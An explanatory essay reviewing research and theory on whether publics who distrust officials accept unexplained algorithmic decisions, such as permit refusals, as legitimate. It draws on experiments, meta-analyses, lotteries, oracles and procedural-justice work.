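# Do distrustful publics find unexplained machine decisions more legitimate?

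## The three claims and what would test them

Public authorities use software to choose organisations for tax audits, admit students to university and place refugees in towns where they are likely to find work. Researchers in law, psychology and political science have mostly found that people rate a human's decision as fairer than a machine's. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) cites exceptions in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement, where people favoured the machine. Some people might do so because they expect very little of the human. If so, those who distrust officials could prefer a machine even when nobody explains its decisions.

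Suppose a woman applies for a permit to run a food stall. An official turns her down, saying that the site is too close to a junction. She believes that the official takes bribes and that a competitor paid one. A year later she applies in another town, where a program decides. It also turns her down, in a letter that gives no reason. She is annoyed but accepts the decision, because she thinks that at least nobody could have bribed the program.

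She may only be glad that the corrupt official is gone, in which case she would have liked the program's reasons too. Or the lack of a reason may have helped, since the official's reason had struck her as an excuse. She may also be wrong about the program, if the same sort of official wrote its rules. Researchers have studied permits of this kind. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK experiment on the use of AI to process permit applications, including immigration visas.

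### Legitimacy, distrust and attitudes to algorithms

The woman grants the program perceived legitimacy, which is the belief among those affected by a decision that it came from a rightful procedure and that they should accept it even if it went against them. The last condition matters because people who get their permit rarely question the procedure. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) uses the term "losers' consent" for when people who did not get their way accept the outcome as fair. In that paper's experiment, all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences.

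A decision is normatively legitimate if it deserves acceptance, whatever people believe about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the idea of legitimacy as belief to the sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate if its subjects had a certain faith in it. In normative theories, legitimacy depends on whether something justifies the regime's power. Either kind can exist without the other, so a bribed official whom everybody trusts has perceived legitimacy but not normative legitimacy.

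Some theorists reject such a sharp split. David Beetham, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not merely when people believe it is legitimate. On that view, the woman's acceptance is fragile because it depends on her belief that officials cannot influence the program. If they can, the refusal is illegitimate by her own standard, and she is unlikely to find out because the letter gives no explanation.

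Her distrust is also institutional, meaning that she expects officials, courts or politicians to act unfairly or corruptly. General distrust is the expectation that people at large will take advantage of you. The woman might leave her stall unlocked among neighbours and still count her change at the town hall. The distinction matters because people build the machines. Someone who distrusts everybody has no obvious reason to trust the programmers, whereas someone who distrusts only officials may see the program as a way around them.

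Or she may see the program as another tool of the permit office. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that trust in institutions can stand in for confidence in the AI systems. If this holds generally, distrust of the permit office should spread to the program, which would seriously weaken the idea that a distrustful public welcomes machines. The review also shows that the field uses "trust" loosely, to mean anything from the reliability of a system to faith in the institution that runs it. A finding that "low-trust" people like or dislike AI therefore means little until one knows whom or what they distrust.

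Algorithm aversion is choosing a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better, or rating the human higher. Algorithm appreciation is giving more weight to advice or decisions because they come from an algorithm. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) links aversion to people discounting an algorithm after seeing it make a few errors, and appreciation to analytical and predictive tasks, where machines seem more objective or consistent.

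Henning and Langenbach describe several ways researchers measure these attitudes. Some studies let people choose who decides, others measure how far advice moves a person's own estimate, and survey experiments ask people to rate fairness or trust. These measures can give different results. The woman with the food stall would choose the program over the official she suspects, but she might choose an honest official over both. Her choice of the program would hardly count as algorithm appreciation, since she has no special regard for algorithms.

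### Four things that get called opacity

A decision is opaque when the people it affects have no explanation available to them of why it came out as it did. People use "opacity", or related terms such as "black box" and "blind", for at least four situations that differ in ways that matter for the evidence.

In the simplest case, somebody withholds the reasons. The permit office knows why it refused but does not say, and it could fix this by adding a paragraph to the letter. The law sometimes allows reasons to be withheld. Henning and Langenbach cite section 39(2) of the German Administrative Procedure Act as an example of a rule that lifts the usual duty to give reasons when a decision is automated.

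With some machine-learning models, the office could not supply the paragraph because nobody can explain the mechanism. The developers can publish the code and still be unable to say which facts about the stall led to the refusal. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, treats access to an algorithm and an explanation of its decision as separate things, and tests them in two scenarios, a denied visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. A counterfactual explanation partly avoids the difficulty by stating what would have changed the result ("a site twenty metres further from the junction would have qualified") without describing the model's inner workings. Researchers use interpretability methods to study those workings directly, finding out from a model's internal activity what it computes and why it acts as it does. Some people want the oversight of advanced AI to depend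 on these methods.

A lottery's result has no reasons behind it that anyone could withhold. If fifty qualified applicants want ten pitches and the town draws names, it cannot explain why the woman lost and the man behind her won, but she can watch the draw. The same is true of sortition, the random selection of citizens for public offices or assemblies. Someone who accepts a draw shows that she can do without a reason for the result, but not that she would accept a procedure she cannot watch.

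Blind review means judging people or work with identifying information withheld from the judge. It is a way to secure impartiality, which means having no personal stake in the outcome and no favourites among those affected. For example, a clerk might assess site plans without seeing the applicants' names. Nothing has to be hidden from the applicants, and the clerk can give each of them a full page of reasons, so blind review isn't opacity as defined above. If distrustful people turn out to like blind review, that supports the idea that they want bias removed from decisions, but not the idea that they want explanations removed.

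A person who receives an unexplained decision from a program can't tell whether its owners are withholding the reasons or don't know them. Many experiments put participants in this position by giving them a decision without reasons and not saying why the reasons are missing. These experiments measure how people react to missing reasons, but they cannot show how people would react on learning that nobody can find out the reasons.

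### The claims, with numbers

Three claims about distrustful people are easy to run together:

- Preference for machines: they rate a machine's decision above a human's.
- Tolerance of opacity: they rate an unexplained machine decision above an explained human one.
- Benefit from opacity: they rate a machine's decision higher when it is unexplained than when it is explained.

Suppose that researchers show people a refused permit and ask how legitimate the refusal was, from 0 to 100. They vary who decided and whether the letter gave reasons, and they record beforehand how far each person trusts officials. The ratings are invented:

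| Group | Explained human | Unexplained human | Explained machine | Unexplained machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust in officials | 40 | 35 | 55 | 50 |
| High trust in officials | 70 | – | – | 45 |

In the low-trust group, machine decisions score 15 points higher than human ones both with explanations (55 against 40) and without them (50 against 35), so preference for machines holds. Tolerance of opacity also holds, because unexplained machine decisions score 50 and explained human decisions score 40. Benefit from opacity fails, because machine decisions score 5 points lower without explanations.

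Tolerance is easy to misread. Under this claim, distrustful citizens rate an unexplained machine decision 10 points above an official's explained one, because they add 15 points for removing the human and deduct 5 for the missing explanation. They would rate the machine higher still if its decision came with an explanation. A newspaper could truthfully report that these citizens prefer a black box to an official who explains himself, but readers would wrongly conclude that they like black boxes. To distinguish tolerance from benefit, a study must include an explained machine decision, so that the effect of removing the human can be separated from the effect of removing the explanation.

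The high-trust group is there for another reason. A claim about distrustful people says that distrust makes a difference, and no set of ratings from distrustful people alone can establish that. If trusting people also put the unexplained machine 10 points ahead of the explained human, the result would be a fact about machines, or about permits, and distrust would have nothing to do with it. In the table they put it 25 points behind. The difference between the groups is

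(50 − 40) − (45 − 70) = 10 − (−25) = 35 points.

In this example, most of the 35-point difference comes from how the two groups rate the human official. Distrustful people rate the unexplained machine only 5 points higher than trusting people do (50 against 45), but they rate the explained official 30 points lower (40 against 70).

The original comparison is still needed alongside the difference. Had the low-trust group given the unexplained machine 38 instead of 50, the groups would still differ by 23 points, but the low-trust group would prefer the explained official by 2. Distrust would then reduce people's objection to an unexplained machine without removing it. A full test of tolerance must check both whether the distrustful rate the unexplained machine higher than the explained official and whether the gap is more favourable to the machine among them than among the trusting.

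Henning and Langenbach collected ratings for a grid of this kind. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three administrative decisions, on a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and university admission. Either a human or an automated system had decided, and the letter gave one of five levels of explanation, from the bare result to the specific cause of the decision in that case. Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7. Compared with an unexplained human decision, a human decision with the specific cause scored 0.82 points higher, a machine decision with the specific cause scored 0.64 higher, and an unexplained machine decision scored 0.58 lower. All three claims fail for this public. Participants rated human decisions fairer than machine decisions both with and without reasons, and they rated the unexplained machine decision 1.4 points below the explained human one and 1.2 below the explained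 machine one.

That large, clear result gives good reason to doubt that people in general prefer unexplained machines. It does not settle what distrustful people think, because the main results average over trusting and distrustful respondents. Using the figures in the invented table, if a fifth of the population belonged to the low-trust group, the average margin of the unexplained machine over the explained human would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−25) = −18 points. Researchers would report a clear rejection of the unexplained machine, even though the low-trust fifth favored it.

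Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) had 7,651 participants judge sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Adding the human reviewer closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Race and politics are at best rough stand-ins for distrust of courts, so the study does not test any of the three claims. It does show that a finding about people in general can be wrong for a group that views the institution differently.

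### What an experiment, a survey and a case can each show

If an experiment randomly assigns participants to read an explained or an unexplained letter, a difference in ratings comes from the explanation. But experimenters can't randomly assign distrust. Low-trust participants may also be poorer or less educated, or have had worse dealings with the state, and any of these could account for a 35-point difference. Most participants are also judging a refusal that happened to somebody else and doesn't affect them.

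Surveys record what people say they want. Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed relied on them, while 12.4% used survey experiments. The University of Southern Denmark's *Danes' support for AI in their interactions with the public sector* reports a survey of 1,300 people in which a third would let an AI decide instantly whether they get a building permit. This is weak evidence that people prefer machines, because respondents may have been attracted by the instant decision rather than the AI. Danes in the same survey generally wanted a human to make the final decision.

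A case in which a government handed decisions to software or a lottery shows whether people appeal, protest, pay up or do nothing when their own permit is at stake. Yasseri and colleagues value field studies for showing behaviour in its natural setting. But a real reform changes several things at once. A town that installs the program may also sack the official, cut the waiting time and put the forms online. If complaints then fall, nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to the machine, let alone to the lack of an explanation.

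## Theories of why an unexplained decision can seem fair

Several scholars have tried to explain why people accept decisions that nobody justifies to them. They wrote mostly about accountants, lotteries, politicians and oracles rather than computers, so their theories have to be adapted to cases such as a program that refuses a permit. Most of the theories give some support to the idea that people prefer machines to human decision-makers. They also support the idea that people tolerate unexplained decisions, but only under conditions that many programs would fail to meet. Psychologists in a rival tradition predict that people will want reasons whether a person or a machine decides.

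### Rules for officials nobody trusts

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt mechanical rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. Porter (1996) gives tax as an example in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*. A body of "accountant-kings" who told each citizen what to pay might do a better job than the tax code, but taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. Taxpayers would more easily accept a tedious code that leaves the collector little choice.

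Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. The congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and didn't examine its calculations closely. In 1936 a new law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. Electricity companies and railroads, which disliked competition from public dams and canals, then sent people to the hearings to make the Corps explain its sampling methods and freight forecasts. The Corps also fought another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, for more than a decade over a dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies' methods of counting benefits gave contradictory answers. Officials eventually concluded that only uniform methods would prevent more such fights, and they brought in economists to apply them. Porter describes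 the economists' influence as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", meaning that others let them take part in important decisions on the assumption that they were only following the rules.

This gives distrustful people a reason to prefer machines. If the woman with the food stall distrusts the permit official, she should prefer a fixed rule to his judgement, and a program is an obvious way to apply one.

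The implications of Porter's history for opacity depend on what people can't see. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead investors and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgement. Regulators insisted on standard categories anyway, because they feared investors would otherwise lose confidence in the accounts. Shareholders therefore receive audited figures that few of them can understand, without an expert's opinion of what the figures mean. This is fairly close to a benefit from opacity, since the regulators expected people to trust the accounts more when they contained less explanation. But the categories were public, and a rival or a court could check whether a firm had followed them.

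Porter's theory is consistent with people tolerating a program that applies published rules but sends only a curt letter. It counts against their tolerating a machine-learning model whose developers cannot say how it decides. Porter writes that the culture of numbers "distrusts what cannot be made explicit and reduced to rules", and such a model is closer to the expert judgement that the rules replaced. The theory also mainly explains why officials adopt rules. The parties who challenged the Corps were companies and agencies with money or territory at stake, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether ordinary citizens found a cost-benefit ratio reassuring.

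### Lotteries and the exclusion of reasons

A rule keeps out an official's bad reasons by specifying which reasons count, while a lottery keeps out all reasons. *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone's report on a 2012 workshop in Dublin, gives two versions of this idea. Peter Stone describes the "sanitizing effect" of a process that no reasons can influence, and Oliver Dowlen describes the "arationality" of lotteries. Both think this property explains when a lottery is worth using and when it is merely a quick way to settle something.

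A lottery also excludes good reasons, an objection Stone accepts. His test, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Luck of the Draw* summarises it, is whether the bad reasons a lottery keeps out outweigh the good ones. A town that draws names for its pitches loses little if a clerk has already rejected every unsafe site and friendship or bribes would otherwise settle the choice, but the draw would be reckless if half of the sites were dangerous.

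The standard historical example is Athens, where lots were used to fill ten-member administrative boards and to choose a different council member each day to preside over the city. Crochetière, in a thesis on the practice, concludes that its main purpose was to stop a political faction from becoming dominant. A faction can't pack a board if it has no say in who sits on it, and someone who wants office in order to take bribes has no better chance of being chosen than anyone else. Delannoi and colleagues are more cautious about whether this was the Athenians' purpose, and note that the Athenians also saw public office as a good to which all citizens had an equal claim. Winners can still be bribed after they are chosen, so they recommend that winners take office immediately and that the authorities control or monitor access to them.

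This argument does not extend to black boxes, although neither a lottery nor an opaque model gives the woman a reason. A comment on Equality by Lot's *Sanitization, Arrationality or should it be called Super-Humanity?* (2012), apparently by Stone, distinguishes judgement calls from coin flips. When he makes a judgement call, the commenter writes, he thinks there are good reasons for his choice but cannot really say what they are. When he flips a coin, he makes sure that no reasons, acknowledged or not, affect the result. An opaque model is like the judgement call, because it responds to facts about the applicant or the stall even if nobody can say which ones. If its developers trained it on the decisions of officials who favoured their friends, it may go on favouring people who resemble those friends.

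The lottery argument therefore implies that a person who thinks officials mostly act on bad reasons should prefer an unexplained draw to an explained human choice. This is similar to tolerance of unexplained machine decisions, but the argument does not support tolerance of machines that weigh evidence in secret. It also concerns only normative legitimacy. Stone and Dowlen say when a draw deserves acceptance, but the losers may still want reasons, even where reasons cannot separate the candidates. The political theorist Jon Elster coined the phrase "rituals of reason" for this habit.

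### Deciders with nothing to gain

The American political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse ran focus groups around the United States in 1997 and a national survey in 1998. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), they concluded that most Americans do not want to make political decisions and "would rather not know all the details" of how others make them. They argue that people most dislike the thought of decision-makers using their position to enrich themselves, and ask for more say mostly to prevent this.

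Theiss-Morse (2002) reports in *The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy* that about 86% of survey respondents agreed that elected officials would help more if they stopped talking and took action. 80% believed that Americans broadly agreed on the country's most important problem, although only 6.5% named crime, the most common answer. Theiss-Morse thinks these beliefs are connected because people who assume that everybody agrees see no honest reason for politicians to argue, and so suspect that special interests are behind the arguments.

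A program cannot take bribes or favour relatives, so this theory suggests that people would prefer machine decisions, at least if they believe that nobody with a stake in the decision controls the program. The theory also suggests that explaining a decision could make it look worse if the explanation lists competing considerations and people take open disagreement as a sign of corruption.

The finding that people don't want the details does not imply that they will tolerate getting no explanation when they ask for one. The book's title alludes to stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar but which their crews can make visible. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue that citizens similarly want accountability to exist without having to watch it, and to be able to call on it on the rare occasions when they care. Having one's own permit refused is surely one of those occasions, and Theiss-Morse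 writes that if people ever did make a request of the system, they would want it taken "with the utmost seriousness". The theory therefore predicts that the woman will happily ignore how the town handles other people's permits but will want an answer about her own.

Machines face a further difficulty because the ideal decider in these studies is empathetic as well as unselfish. *Who do the people want to govern?*, a later paper by Hibbing and colleagues, argues that people want elites to keep making the important decisions, but only after those elites have come to deeply understand the problems of ordinary people. Many people would doubt that a program can understand those problems in this way. Surveys that offer experts or AI as replacements for politicians test whether a lack of self-interest is enough on its own.

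### Why people believe oracles

People in most societies have consulted oracles, often about serious matters. In *Why divination?*, the anthropologist Boyer (2020) attributes the credibility of oracles partly to "ostensive detachment". The diviner shows that the answer is not his own, for example by letting an animal or a thrown object produce it, which makes people think it less likely that anyone's interests influenced the answer. According to Boyer, this matters most when an answer will harm someone, as when a small community has to decide who caused a misfortune.

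Zeitlyn's *Spiders In and Out of Court* describes how the Mambila of Cameroon practise divination with a spider or, more often, a land crab. The diviner places a stick on one side of the animal's burrow and a stone on the other, and lays two leaf cards over the hole. He asks a question with two possible answers, one for the stick and one for the stone, and covers everything with a pot. After ten or fifteen minutes he lifts the lid to see which way the cards have moved. Witchcraft is a crime in Cameroon, and a village court may treat the result as the principal evidence of it. The diviners testify when the case goes to a national court.

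The Banen, who live further south, also consult spiders, but they don't use the results as evidence in court. Zeitlyn notes that the Banen method leaves the diviner more room for interpretation. Among the Mambila, two respected diviners with no personal involvement must carry out the procedure before it can identify a witch. This fits Boyer's theory well, because the court relies on the oracle where people with a stake in the result have the least opportunity to influence it. But the two societies also differ in their chiefs and their systems of descent, so the comparison can't show that the tighter procedure makes the oracle acceptable in court.

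Nobody explains why the crab pushed a card towards the stone, but the surrounding procedure is quite transparent. Most Mambila men know the basic rules for reading the cards, and diviners often put questions to a second pot to check for consistency. In an interview with CaMP Anthropology, Zeitlyn said that other diviners may dismiss a reading as worthless if whoever gave it did not follow the procedure correctly.

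Clients are suspicious too. Hong (2025), in *Divination*, collects cases of people who openly say that many diviners are liars and who test them with questions only the client can answer. The Azande of central Africa gave poison to a chicken and asked the oracle to kill it if a man was guilty of adultery. If the bird died, they checked the verdict by poisoning another and asking the oracle to spare it if the first verdict was true. Poison that was too strong would kill both birds and leave the accusation unconfirmed.

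Boyer's theory supports the idea that people prefer machines. It also supports the idea that they tolerate unexplained decisions if they can see that no interested person controls the result. Most office software does not meet that condition, because it runs out of sight on the office's own computers. The oracle's clients also think it knows the answer, which people may not believe of an unfamiliar program. If they thought the oracle was detached but knew nothing, consulting it would be just another way of drawing lots. Mambila told Zeitlyn that the crab must itself be a witch, or it would not know about witchcraft.

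One could extend the theory to explain why withholding an explanation might make a decision seem fairer. An explanation that sounds like an official wrote it might remind the woman that people are responsible for the program, making it seem less detached from them. This is speculative, and an explanation that the program visibly generated by itself might not have this effect.

The Mambila case also shows how widely perceived legitimacy can differ from normative legitimacy. Courts have sentenced people to between six months and ten years on such charges, and several people from one village spent more than a year in custody before they were acquitted. A crab's lack of a stake in the outcome doesn't make it a reliable source of evidence.

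### Voice, reasons and respect

Research on procedural justice starts from the opposite assumption, that people care a great deal about how an authority treats them. In laboratory experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker found that people thought a courtroom procedure fairer when disputants controlled how their own case was presented, even though someone else made the final decision. The psychologist Tom Tyler extended this work to real courts and police forces. He argued that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they had a chance to speak, if the authority seemed neutral and well-meaning, and if it treated them with respect.

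When the official cites the nearby junction as his reason for refusing the stall, he shows that he looked at the woman's application. She can check whether the junction is really that close, and move the stall if it is. She also learns that the office thinks it owes her an answer. An unexplained refusal gives her none of this, and she may not even know whether any person or machine considered her statement.

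Theiss-Morse describes a 1985 study by Tyler and colleagues of a traffic and misdemeanour court in Illinois. Defendants who believed they had been able to make their case saw the judge's decision as more legitimate, and more readily accepted decisions that went against them, than defendants who believed they had no voice. But the comparison relies on what defendants believed about their own hearings, and those who liked the judge for another reason may have remembered the judge listening more than he or she did.

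This theory contradicts benefit from opacity, since it implies that a machine that gives reasons should do better than one that doesn't, as it did in Henning and Langenbach's German experiment. The theory is less definite about preference for machines. Neutrality is one of the things people look for, and an official who takes bribes offers none. The woman might gain more from the program's neutrality than she loses in voice and respect, and tolerance would follow if she gained enough to make up for the missing reasons as well. The theory doesn't specify how to weigh these factors against each other, so it allows this result but doesn't predict it.

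Theiss-Morse objects that the evidence comes from the wrong sort of decider. People generally believe that a judge has no stake in the case, but that members of Congress act in their own interest most of the time. She gives the example of Jane, who can make a decision that benefits herself at your expense. If you plead with Jane first and she does it anyway, you know that she understood what she was doing to you. When Hibbing and Theiss-Morse tested this in an experiment, people who had told a self-interested decider what they wanted were much more upset with both the outcome and the process than people who had no chance to say anything.

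This result is a serious problem for the view that more voice always helps. It suggests that distrust can reverse an effect that is reliable among people who trust the decider. Distrust would have to cause a similar reversal for unexplained decisions to seem more legitimate. But the experiment varied whether people could speak, not whether the decider gave reasons. Tyler could also reply that an authority that hears people out and then acts in its own interest has not treated them with respect, so his theory does not predict that they would be content.

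Voice can have other drawbacks. Theiss-Morse cites the political scientist Jane Mansbridge's study of town meetings in New England, where several residents said that eloquent neighbours made them feel inferior and kept them quiet. Someone like that might rather submit a form to a computer than speak at a hearing, but she could still want an explanation if she were refused.

### What an explanation is worth to someone who expects lies

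Distrust could plausibly make explanations useless without making them harmful. Bayes' rule, the rational way to revise a probability given new evidence, makes the difference clear. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose the woman thinks it 40% likely that the permit official is honest. She expects an honest official to offer a plausible explanation 90% of the time. She also thinks that dishonest officials are good at this, and manage it 80% of the time. He offers one. The probability that he is honest is now

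(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.36 / 0.84 ≈ 43%.

His explanation has gained him 3 points. Now suppose she thinks that dishonest officials struggle to make up a plausible story, and succeed only 30% of the time. The same explanation gives

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 67%.

She distrusted the official equally in both cases, at 40%, but she thought an explanation was easier to fake in one than in the other. Studies that measure only trust in officials would not detect this difference, and two people with the same trust score could react very differently to the same letter.

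Silence doesn't help the official in either case. If he could have explained himself and did not, her estimate in the first case that he is honest falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.12) = 25%, because honest officials are silent less often than dishonest ones. If a rule forbids all officials to give reasons, she learns nothing from his silence and her estimate stays at 40%, slightly below the 43% it would reach if he explained himself.

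Suppose she also thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody has tampered with the program, which never gives reasons, and she judges legitimacy only by the chance that the process is honest. She prefers the program if explanations are easy to fake, because she then puts the chance that the official who explained himself is honest at 43%, but she prefers the official if they are hard to fake, because that chance rises to 67%. Her tolerance of opacity can therefore change with how easy explanations are to fake, even if her initial trust in the official and the program stays the same.

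The program gains nothing from being opaque. Suppose it gave reasons that were as easy to fake as the official's in the first case, so that a sound program would produce a plausible reason 90% of the time and a rigged program would do so 80% of the time. Hearing a plausible reason would still slightly raise her estimate that the program is sound, from 60% to 63%.

### What benefit from opacity would need

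An explanation can lower people's rating of a machine, most simply by revealing a criterion they object to. For example, the program might refuse the woman's permit because stalls run by people from her part of town tend to close within a year. If the letter left out this reason, she might assume that the junction was the problem.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she rates an unexplained refusal at 60 out of 100, a refusal with an acceptable reason at 70 and one with an offensive reason at 20. If a fraction *p* of the reasons offend her, explained refusals average 70 − 50*p*, which is below 60 once *p* exceeds one in five. Distrustful people might be more likely to pass that threshold if they object to more of the criteria officials choose.

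This works only as long as she doesn't think too hard about the missing explanation. If she knew that one reason in three was offensive, she would have no grounds for rating an unexplained refusal as if its reason were probably fine. Withholding the reason would also improve only perceived legitimacy, since the program counts her address against her whether or not she knows it.

Explanations could also reduce trust by being too polished. If someone thinks that honest officials give a polished explanation 60% of the time and dishonest ones 90%, hearing one lowers her estimate of the chance that the official is honest from 40% to 31%. People who have received many lawyerly letters may well reason like this. They would presumably be less suspicious of a program that sends everyone a reason in the same format, because its polish would not be a sign of dishonesty.

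Secret criteria might also seem fair because they are harder to exploit, a possibility that comes from Porter's account of tax. Accountants search each new set of rules for loopholes, the authorities add more rules, and the accountants start again. An applicant who believes that her competitor has a clever lawyer might therefore be glad that the program's criteria are secret. This is a reason to withhold the rules before people apply, but she could still want to know afterwards why she lost. In practice, it is hard to explain decisions and keep the rules secret, since a lawyer who collects enough refusal letters can work out much of the rule.

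Finally, being told the reason for a rejection can hurt. Delannoi and colleagues suggest that people who lose a draw for public office need not feel inferior to the winners, because everyone can see that merit played no part, although they call the strength of this effect an open question. An applicant for a pitch might prefer losing a draw to getting a letter that explains why her business plan was the worst of fifty. A program that gave no explanation would spare her the letter, but she would still know that it had compared her with the other applicants.

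## Experiments offering a choice between a human and a machine

Most of the theories predict that people who distrust an official will prefer a machine. Researchers can test this by letting people choose between the two, or by telling some participants that a person made a decision and others that a machine did. The results are evidence about preference for machines but much less so about opacity, because most of these experiments give no participant an explanation.

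### How people react to machines in general

Two findings that seem to conflict prompted much of this research. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes later avoided it, even when it outperformed human judgement. In 2019 Logg and colleagues found that people followed identical advice more readily if they thought it came from an algorithm. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people often feel more confident in algorithmic advice even though they know little or nothing about how the algorithm works. People rarely know how a human adviser reached an opinion either, so this confidence doesn't necessarily show a preference for opacity.

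Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, reviewed 17 studies and found that people regularly preferred to rely on humans. The preference was stronger for subjective tasks and moral questions, among experts, and after an algorithm had failed. The exceptions were investment advice and numerical tasks with a right answer.

Later reviewers have combined far more studies. They usually express results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so they can compare studies that used different scales. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

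*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants. It explains the conflicting findings by proposing that people's preferences depend on whether they think AI is more capable than a human at the task, and whether they think the task calls for attention to the individual. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations where AI seemed more capable and individual attention unnecessary, and favoured humans by 0.50 in all other settings. According to MIT Sloan, people prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting. Someone whose permit is at stake probably wants attention to her own case, so this theory predicts that she would prefer a human.

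Effects vary a lot around the averages. With eight outliers removed, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives a prediction interval of −0.14 to 0.67 for the settings that favour AI. The true effect should fall within that range in four out of five new studies of that kind, so some publics would prefer the human even in those settings.

*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) is the newest analysis of decisions about job applicants and employees. It combines 365 results from 73 samples, with 24,578 participants. People reacted more negatively to algorithmic decisions than to human ones, with a correlation of −0.13 (*d* of roughly −0.26). The correlation was −0.13 for fairness and −0.20 for trust. It was largest, at −0.21, for interactional justice (how respectfully people feel treated),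 as one would expect from Tyler's work on respect.

People may be getting used to machines. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. The average effect was −0.21, but it was smaller in more realistic studies and shrank over time, to close to zero in the most recent years. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes*, still found that customers respond less favourably to AI on average, across 95 articles. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative reactions to robots and other embodied AI, whereas *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports that people have a stronger liking for robots than for algorithms without a body.

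None of this establishes how distrustful people react. *AI aversion or appreciation?* tests factors such as the type of AI, the study design and the country's unemployment rate, but not whether participants distrusted the human or whether anyone explained the decision. Moritz and colleagues compared applicants with employees and interviews with CV screening, among other things, but also left out distrust and explanation. Evidence on distrust has to come from individual experiments.

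### Choosing the algorithm, then rating it lower

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) studied people affected by decisions, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied people deciding whether to use an algorithm themselves. Their 212 participants came from the University of Hamburg's volunteer pool, and 98% were students.

Participants first earned tokens by luck in a coin toss, by effort in counting zeros against the clock, and by talent in a puzzle from an intelligence test. The researchers then put them in pairs, showed both members what each had earned, and asked whether another participant or an algorithm should decide how to divide the pair's earnings. The human decision-maker received a flat fee and was told only to be fair. If the two members of a pair disagreed, one of their choices was picked at random. Each participant went through this six times with different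 partners.

The researchers had asked 506 people in Britain and Germany what a fair division would be, and the algorithm imitated their answers. For example, when one player had 100 effort tokens and the other had none, about 76% of these people left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with that probability. The participants in Hamburg knew that the algorithm relied on a survey of several hundred people, but not how it turned the answers into a decision. Chugunova and Luhan deliberately withheld this, reasoning that people also use satnavs without knowing how they calculate a route.

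Participants chose the algorithm about 63% of the time, even when they had no particular reason to think the human would be biased. The researchers had expected the opposite because earlier studies had found people especially averse to algorithms in moral matters.

The researchers had also expected suspicion to make a difference. At the start, everyone had picked a favourite from two paintings, a trivial choice that can make people favour others who chose the same one. Some participants then learned which painting the human decider preferred. Participants who wanted an impartial decider should have chosen the algorithm more often when the human shared their partner's taste. Participants chose it 64.6% of the time when the human shared their partner's taste, 63.4% when the human shared their own and 63.3% when nobody's taste was known.

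Participants who knew about the shared taste in paintings rated the eventual decisions about a third of a point lower on a seven-point scale, for both fairness and satisfaction. They seem to have noticed the risk of favouritism and disliked it without seeing the algorithm as the remedy. This is evidence against the idea that impartiality explains the appeal of machines, although a shared taste in paintings is a much weaker reason for suspicion than a bribe.

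When participants saw the decisions, they rated the human ones about a quarter of a point higher, after allowing for how the tokens had been divided. They cared much more about consistency, and rated a division about 1.4 points less fair if it followed no recognisable principle of fairness, regardless of who had made it. The algorithm produced such divisions 13% of the time and the humans 3%, because the algorithm drew separately for each kind of token. This difference would lower the algorithm's average rating by a further (0.13 − 0.03) × 1.4 = 0.14 points relative to the humans'.

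Most of these students chose the machine, but they rated the human's decisions higher. The ratings are the better guide to perceived legitimacy, which depends on how people regard a decision once they have it. Participants who got their preferred decider didn't rate the decision any higher. If a government automated its benefits office because 63% of claimants had asked for it, claimants could end up slightly less satisfied than before.

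Choices and ratings can also differ in the other direction. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but rated AI advice just as highly when they only had to judge it. The two results don't contradict each other, because taking advice is different from submitting to a decision. Still, it would be rash to infer ratings from choices, or choices from ratings.

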